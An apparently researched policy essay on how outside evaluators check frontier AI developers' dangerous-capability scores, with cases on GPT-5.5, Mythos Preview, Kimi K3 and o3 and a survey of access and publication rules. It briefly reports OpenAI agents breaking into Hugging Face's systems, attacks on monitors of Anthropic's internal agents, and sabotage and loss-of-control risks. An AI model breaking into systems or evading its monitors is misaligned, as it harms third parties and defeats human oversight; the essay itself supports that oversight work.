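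Refusals can explain only part of the change. The checkpoint refused 4.9% of the time, so excluding refusals would raise its score from 53.2% to about 56%, still nearly four points below the higher score. SecureBio had planned to repeat its tests on the released GPT-5.5, because the checkpoints differed slightly from it, and the higher score may come from that retest. Neither organisation explains the difference. An explanation would be useful because developers often base arguments on the size of the improvement between two models, and here the improvement is either nine points or 15.

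In a third SecureBio test, ReproBAIT, an agent must rebuild a biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. OpenAI reports 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 82% for GPT-5.5, while SecureBio's summary gives 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both accounts are probably right, because they cover different versions of the model. OpenAI's 85% is for the "railfree" version, SecureBio's and OpenAI's name for a helpful-only model, and SecureBio's 82% is for the launch candidate. The launch candidate, the version closest to the public product, therefore did no better than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's choice of the higher figure is right for estimating what an attacker might get out of the model, as long as readers notice which version it describes.

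SecureBio also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards after its limited release in June. The model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models on that test refuse more than 90%. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work omits this result, presumably because SecureBio obtained it later.

### GPT-5.5 on two kinds of cyber range

In the same report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI says the model passed 93% of the scenarios on OpenAI's own cyber ranges and succeeded in one of ten attempts on a range built by UK AISI. Most of that difference could come from how each team counts successes. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each of 15 scenarios and counted a scenario as passed if at least one attempt succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of them. UK AISI reported the share of attempts that succeeded on a single range.

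OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in only 10% of its attempts would therefore pass about 81% of the time, since all 16 attempts would fail with probability 0.9^16, or 19%. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 would have passed UK AISI's range, where it succeeded in one of ten attempts. The ranges also differ in difficulty. UK AISI's has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. The counting rule makes a large difference on shorter tasks too. On UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts but solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts.

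About three weeks later, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had succeeded in three of ten attempts on the same range, The Last Ones, instead of one in ten. It didn't mention the earlier figure or explain the change, and OpenAI's report still gives one in ten. If these were two separate sets of ten attempts on the same model, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 58% of the time, so there is no reason to suspect an error by either organisation. But the first figure came from a checkpoint that OpenAI called representative of the launch version, and a reader can't tell whether the second came from the same checkpoint.

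The outside testers' conclusions about GPT-5.5 match OpenAI's more closely than their individual numbers do. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cyber risk but below "Critical", its top level. Under its definitions, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, and a Critical one can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The outside testers' findings, as OpenAI summarises them, are all consistent with a rating of High but not Critical.

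- **Irregular** found that the model may remove some existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, which is close to the wording of the High level. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of its 11 long scenarios, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4, and its average success rate rose from 9% to 26%.
- **UK AISI** judged that the model may be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once somebody has given it a way in. Its ranges had no active defenders.
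- **CAISI** found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on its cyber benchmarks. When its experts probed the model by hand, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

None of these outsiders checked the test that matters most for ruling out the top rating, Critical. In that test, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 spend days trying to attack widely used, hardened software, including browsers, with a large amount of computing power. The model found promising flaws but did not turn them into a complete working attack. OpenAI attributes this to poor judgement about which leads to pursue, a weakness that a better scaffold or a human supervisor might partly make up for. Its report lists no outside run of this test. The claim that GPT-5.5 is not Critical therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own work, although three outside teams support the claim that it is at least High.

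### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of exaggeration

In April 2026, some critics suspected Anthropic of making Claude Mythos Preview look more dangerous than it was, whereas critics usually suspect developers of the reverse. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of what it called a large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) sets out the sceptics' case, including their argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

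The main outside evidence agrees with Anthropic about the direction of the change. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network rather than in the industrial part. A later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

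UK AISI obtained these results on its own tasks, so they don't confirm any particular number in Anthropic's report. UK AISI also said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because the test ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The sceptics were right that GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos Preview. It scored 66.7% on expert-level tasks, with a margin of error of about 16 points, which includes Mythos Preview's 73%. OpenAI says UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on these tasks, within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That short gap is a good argument against treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it does little to show that Anthropic overstated what the model could do, since both models might have been dangerous.

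### Kimi K3 and a missing developer's figure

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives detailed results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but includes no figures from the developer. It compares the model only with other models that the two government institutes had tested.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model | Most capable US models, on average |
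|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | – |
| ExploitBench, tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Without a figure from Moonshot, the assessment can't show whether the company reported its results accurately. It does provide an outside baseline, and Moonshot would have to explain these results if it later claimed that Kimi K3 is harmless in cyberattacks. The model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The institutes concluded from that one success that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own when directed to. Another team could easily miss that capability, because if the true success rate is 10%, ten new attempts would all fail about 35% of the time.

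ExploitBench would be a good place to start a true rerun. This public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The institutes had run only selected tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted at the time. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights four days after the institutes published, and an outsider who downloaded them would have more freedom, though the hosted model may have behaved differently.

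The outsider would also need the institutes' scoring rule. When OpenAI runs ExploitBench, it makes five attempts at each flaw and credits the model with any of 16 skills it shows at least once. A model that shows a skill in 20% of its attempts would average 20% over single attempts, but would get credit about 67% of the time under OpenAI's rule. Comparing one developer's 67% with another tester's 20% would suggest a large difference in capability between identical models. The institutes' account gives the overall scores but not the number of attempts at each flaw or the method used to combine them.

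The institutes also estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on a common scale with other models, but they based its estimate on ExploitBench alone. A model that was weak at browser flaws but strong at attacking networks would therefore look less capable than it is. To allow for this, the institutes give Kimi K3's estimate a wider margin of error than those of the other models.

### OpenAI's claim for o3 in mathematics

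The best-known public gap between a developer's score and an outsider's comes from a mathematics test rather than a dangerous capability evaluation, but virology or cyber scores could differ in the same way. In December 2024, when OpenAI announced its model o3, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company could get over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems on which every other available model scored under 2%. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, and Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, measured about 10%, as Dataconomy (2025) reported.

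The gap of about 15 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about three points if both teams had used 300 questions and run each once. Two other explanations are plausible. Chen had said the December score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used far more computation on each problem than usual. OpenAI may also have used a different version of the model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes the 25% as a likely upper bound, from a version with more computing power than the one released to the public.

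If the released o3 were run with the December settings, a score near 25% would mean that the extra computing explained the gap, and a score still near 10% would point to the model version. An outsider could not run this test alone, because it would require the December settings and a very large budget. Chen had disclosed the unusual settings, though only briefly during a livestream, so the claim was not false. But customers who expected the released model to score 25% would have overestimated its score by a factor of two and a half, and a government that relied on the figure to judge a dangerous capability would have made the same mistake.

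The case also raised a question about who holds the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for all but 50 of these, which Epoch AI holds back. If a model scored 25% on the other 250 and 10% on the 50, the gap would be about three standard errors, strong evidence that it had trained on the 250. A gap of five points would be only about one standard error, so comparing the two scores can detect heavy leakage but not a slight advantage.

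Like SecureBio, Epoch AI wrote a test that OpenAI then used on its own models, and could run it again on the released product. An outside organization that owns the test doesn't have to ask the developer for the questions and can withhold some of them from the developer.

### METR's objections to Anthropic's risk reports

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk rather than its scores. In the first review, METR (2025) examined a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts.

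For the next review, of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026). METR marked where its conclusions depended on evidence the public can't see, and assessed whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. The marks show readers where they have to trust METR because they can't check the evidence themselves.

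Anthropic sent METR a first version of that report on 11 February 2026 and a revised one on 3 March. METR (2026) published reviews of both, with an appendix on how they differ. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version. The two reviews are an unusually clear record of a developer changing its argument during an outside review. If METR had published only the second, readers would have seen less disagreement than there had been.

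METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, which concerns the risk that models speed up AI development until people lose control of it. It reviewed the report as it stood on 27 April, then again with the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Some objections remained in the second review. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR doubts the survey evidence because its own research suggests that people answering similar surveys judge such things poorly. METR also thinks the argument misses the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before it can do all of it.

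METR could not have arrived at the second objection by rerunning Anthropic's tests. Even if a rerun had confirmed that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher, the model might still make a hundred researchers twice as fast. However, METR's reviewers did not rerun Anthropic's tests as part of these reviews, so they could have missed a wrong number in the report. The review of the February report also covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview by the time METR published the review in May.

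### How the cases ended

The table sorts the cases by outcome. It includes a few described in earlier sections, and some cases could fit in more than one row.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Explained by different settings | o3 on two formats of the virology test; GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's cyber ranges and UK AISI's |
| Partly explained, with no test of the explanation | o3 on FrontierMath |
| Corrected or revised | OpenAI's sentence on GPT-5.5's guardrails, without notice; Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 and sabotage |
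| Retested | Claude Opus 4, which Apollo Research tested as an early snapshot and again after release |
| Reported side by side | GPT-5.6 Sol on the virology questions, in near agreement |
| Left unanswered | GPT-5.5's two scores on World-Class Bio; its two results on The Last Ones |

No developer in these cases publicly withdrew or lowered a capability score after an outsider got a different one, and none published a joint account of the gap with the outsider, as the three institutes did after their maths pilot. The corrections concerned sentences and arguments. This may mean that developers' scores are mostly sound, or that outsiders seldom have enough access to show that a score is wrong, because a developer can attribute almost any gap to a different checkpoint, scaffold or budget.

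In each of the two unresolved cases, both of the differing results came from outside testers. These cases are also the easiest to settle, because SecureBio or UK AISI could add one sentence saying which version of GPT-5.5 it tested each time.

### Which disagreements become public

These cases are not a fair sample of all outside tests, because developers and testers decide what to publish. OpenAI has released excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under these terms, a model's pre-release outputs and any work the tester bases on them are confidential, and the tester needs written approval to publish. One excerpt exempts results from the publicly available version. Testers are therefore freer to report a discrepancy in a released model than in an early checkpoint. The largest numerical gap here, for o3, came to light after the model's release, which fits this pattern.

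OpenAI's approval process does not necessarily suppress unfavorable results, but a tester may leave out a surprising result to avoid a long argument over it. In one of the excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, so some disagreements from 2025 might not become public until 2027.

Testers have different terms for publishing their findings. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for redaction but does not let them hide unfavourable findings. It publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where it thinks public disclosure is appropriate, and it publishes corrections. Without that policy, nobody outside the two organisations could have compared OpenAI's summaries with SecureBio's wording. SecureBio appears often in these cases partly because it is open, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI's accounts of SecureBio's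 work are less reliable than other developers' accounts of other testers' work.

Publicity creates a bias in the other direction. Several news outlets covered the gap between 25% and 10% for o3, but a two-point difference on a virology test would not make the news, and two teams that get the same score may not report it. Disagreements that a tester and a developer settle before release are also hard to see, unless the tester publishes its earlier draft, as METR did. The number of public disagreements therefore can't show how often developers' results are wrong. Estimating that would take a list of every outside test, including those with unpublished results.

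## Rules on access, publication and response

Nobody publishes such a list, partly because developers have so much control over outside testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that the leading companies hold the data, logs and models testers need, so they largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what becomes public. The table shows how far each main law and agreement changes this.

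| Arrangement | Can the outsider demand what a rerun needs? | May it publish without the developer's approval? | Must the developer answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the outsider is the Commission or an expert it appoints | Yes, but it must protect trade secrets | Yes, to the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | No; the developer must offer adequate access | Mostly yes after release; before release, the contract decides | No, though outside reports go to the AI Office |
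| CAISI's agreements | No | Depends on the agreement and the administration | No |
| UK AISI's agreements | No | Depends on the agreement | No |
| California and New York law | No | Not covered | No, but the state can penalise false statements |
| Illinois law | No; the developer hires an auditor every year | The audit clause doesn't say | The audit clause doesn't say |

### Laws in the EU and three American states

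The European Commission has the strongest powers of any outsider, under the EU AI Act. Article 91 lets it require a developer to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. If this information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

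Articles 91 and 92 should together be enough for the Commission to repeat a developer's test, although neither mentions doing so. The Commission could ask for the questions, rubric and logs under Article 91 and for the model under Article 92. However, neither article obliges a developer to keep an old checkpoint, so the version behind a published score might no longer exist when the Commission asks for it. The articles don't mention helpful-only models either, and a company could argue that it only has to provide the model it sells. UK AISI or METR can't use the powers unless the Commission appoints them. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet used the powers to repeat a developer's test.

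The Act is also the only arrangement in the table that can force a developer to act on an outsider's finding. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. A signatory can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what this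 means. Evaluators may run only their own tests, so a signatory can comply without anyone reproducing any of its results.

Two other provisions of the Code are more useful for checking a reported score. Signatories must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a larger random sample if it asks. If 5% of all grades were wrong, the Office would have only a 23% chance of seeing a wrong one in five samples. A larger sample would let it spot-check the grading properly without access to the model, though the developer would still draw the sample. The other provision protects outsiders who test a model after release. The developer normally can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

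American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that invented a score could therefore be breaking the law, but the law gives outsiders no access to the model or the test to check the score.

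New York came closest to a rule on reproducing developers' tests. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The records had to be detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure, but the act would not have given those parties a right to use the model. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's law, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 seems to omit the replication clause.

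Illinois goes further than California on outside scrutiny. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the state's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". An auditor might rerun a test that the company says it carried out. But because the audit is about compliance, the auditor could also just confirm from the records that the test took place.

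States can also investigate through lawsuits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", shown by 80 incidents. A court can order a company to disclose internal records, which might include test logs. Checking a score this way is slow, and the result would probably come too late to affect the model's release.

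### Voluntary access in Washington and London

CAISI relies on agreements that developers are free to refuse. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing after release and in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers had frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, which are among the hardest things for an outsider to get. But Edwards does not suggest that CAISI also receives the developers' own tasks and graders, so it probably runs mostly its own tests. Classified results are of little use to the public, and the administration has already shown that it can stop CAISI from publishing.

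UK AISI had a good record of getting access to models until September 2026, when it did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1. ITPro reported that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chairman that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the US. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reportedly without giving the institute access to them either. According to Politico's sources, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the companies to withhold them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not always prevented the institute from getting access, because it had tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's public release earlier that month.

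In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list the others, so it's unclear from the announcement whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

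He has good reason to be cautious. The institute lost access because of decisions in San Francisco and Washington that had nothing to do with the quality of its work, and it had no way to object under British law. Reruns are especially vulnerable to losing access because they need one particular version of a model, sometimes months after the first test.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Evaluators have tried to set their own terms. AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). The standard also covers conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and protection of sensitive information.

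SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of the model without filters or safety training, and in its reports it lists the configurations it received and says if they were insufficient. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. When it redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. These commitments bind SecureBio but not the developer, so if a company refuses access, SecureBio can only decline the work or mention the refusal in its report.

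Some of SecureBio's practices protect its tests but make differences in scores harder to explain. It keeps some tasks entirely private and adds canary strings, unique markers that help to reveal whether a test has leaked. When it runs private tests for developers, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary statistics, so that companies can't train their models towards particular tasks. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent the developer from comparing results question by question. A neutral institute could receive both sets of results and make the comparison without showing the questions to the developer.

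Developers set their own conditions, which often matter more. Before publication, OpenAI checks testers' work for secrets, which is easy to justify, and for accuracy, which lets it dispute the findings before anyone else sees them. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published also make the agreement's terms confidential, so a tester may not be free to tell readers what it agreed to. METR did disclose the main condition in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, where it wrote that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". The need to protect trade secrets explains the lawyers' role, but it is harder to see why the communications team should approve an independent evaluation.

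Google DeepMind kept even more control over the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), outside testers gave the company their analyses and raw data, and the company's experts rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. Readers saw only the company's account of the findings, although the testers may well have found everything that mattered.

Looser terms are possible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies had no right to approve METR's industry-wide report.

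### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day. Both companies had already tried this on a small scale. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, staff of METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved.

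On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary and doesn't set out how the assessments should work, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters report. The accord leaves each company to negotiate access, publication and response.

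Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". As late as 5 October, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. RBC-Ukraine reported that OpenAI had changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack, although the researchers said their main conclusions were unaffected. More than 200 people signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews.

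Anthropic announced much better terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

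Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier for its review of the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. That requirement seems hard to reconcile with SecureBio's rule that developers may not conceal unfavourable findings, unless Anthropic never refuses approval. Anthropic has said it will consider wider rights after the review.

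Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. METR's access is comparable, but it doesn't have the same authority behind it. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners work for the regulator and the bank can't remove or replace them.

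OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are narrower. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. It can query intermediate checkpoints and examine code, data and training results, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

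Under an unusual rule in its publication terms, Apollo Research can't publish information from talks with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer mentioned that OpenAI ran a test four times and reported the lowest score, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before it could publish this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

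Mowshowitz thinks the partners are well chosen but that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

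Embedded evaluators are well placed to rerun a dangerous capability test, because the checkpoint, tasks, graders and logs are all on the company's systems. So far they have mostly done other work. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment and on automated research, and an account of attacks on OpenAI's monitoring system. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations, which is perhaps the closest to a check on a developer's tests, but those evaluations measure alignment rather than dangerous capabilities. Charnock, Williams and colleagues also leave reruns of dangerous capability tests out of the three areas they recommend assessing first. An embedded team could add a few with little extra work, for example by choosing ten published scores at random and recomputing them from the logs.

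### How often developers respond in public

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on what happens after outside evaluators report a finding. It began with 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, which the team then narrowed down.

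| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Of those, findings that met pre-set criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |

The study counted a company as having responded only if it publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The study found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case of binding action.

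The 86% figure measures public accountability and may overstate the share of problems that companies ignored, because a developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. Such fixes may be common, since UK AISI and CAISI often pass on their findings before release. The true share of neglected findings would be under half only if companies had dealt privately with at least 65 of the 154. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it, which is itself a problem.

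The study's definition of a response probably leaves out corrected scores, because a correction is not a mitigation, yet correction is the response that matters most after a rerun. If an institute showed that a developer's 43% should have been 50%, and the developer published the correction without changing the model, the study could still count the finding as having no response. Conversely, a developer could get credit for responding by adding a safeguard, even if it left the wrong number in its report. A study of reruns would need to record corrections and explanations separately.

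### A duty to respond, or voluntary cooperation

The Belfer Center's team compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose a more detailed plan for embedded assessments, in which evaluators would report publicly at least every quarter. A senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings, and the developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and its progress on them. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the system matures, to a government body. Stephen Casper worked on both papers, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent papers would be.

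The argument for voluntary cooperation is that it has already produced results. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and credits such collaborations with quick fixes and stronger safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI calls itself a "constructive partner" to developers. Anthropic has given METR much more access than the state laws require. Companies might share less if every finding could become evidence against them. A public reply could also help attackers if it came before the developer had fixed the flaw.

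These are good arguments for confidentiality and reasonable deadlines, but weak arguments against a duty to reply. A company could have 30 days to answer in private and longer to answer in public, with an exception for flaws it has yet to fix. It would not have to agree with the evaluator, and a developer with nothing to hide would lose very little. If a rerun gave a different result, the reply could be half a page stating which checkpoint and settings produced the published score and whether the developer would correct that score, explain the gap or allow a retest.

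*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes a compromise borrowed from software security. Evaluators would submit flaw reports in a standard format, and developers would set up programmes to receive them and coordinate disclosure. This would help most with faults that anyone can find in a released product, and less with unreleased models, because evaluators need access to a model before they can find flaws to report.

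If developers have a duty to respond only to the evaluators they admit, they may admit fewer, or choose the ones least likely to object. The duty therefore has to come with some right of access, even if only for one public body and a handful of reruns a year. The Commission can already demand access for such reruns from any developer that sells its models in the EU. In Britain, Parliament would first have to give UK AISI a similar power, which might still not cover a model that its developer keeps in the US.
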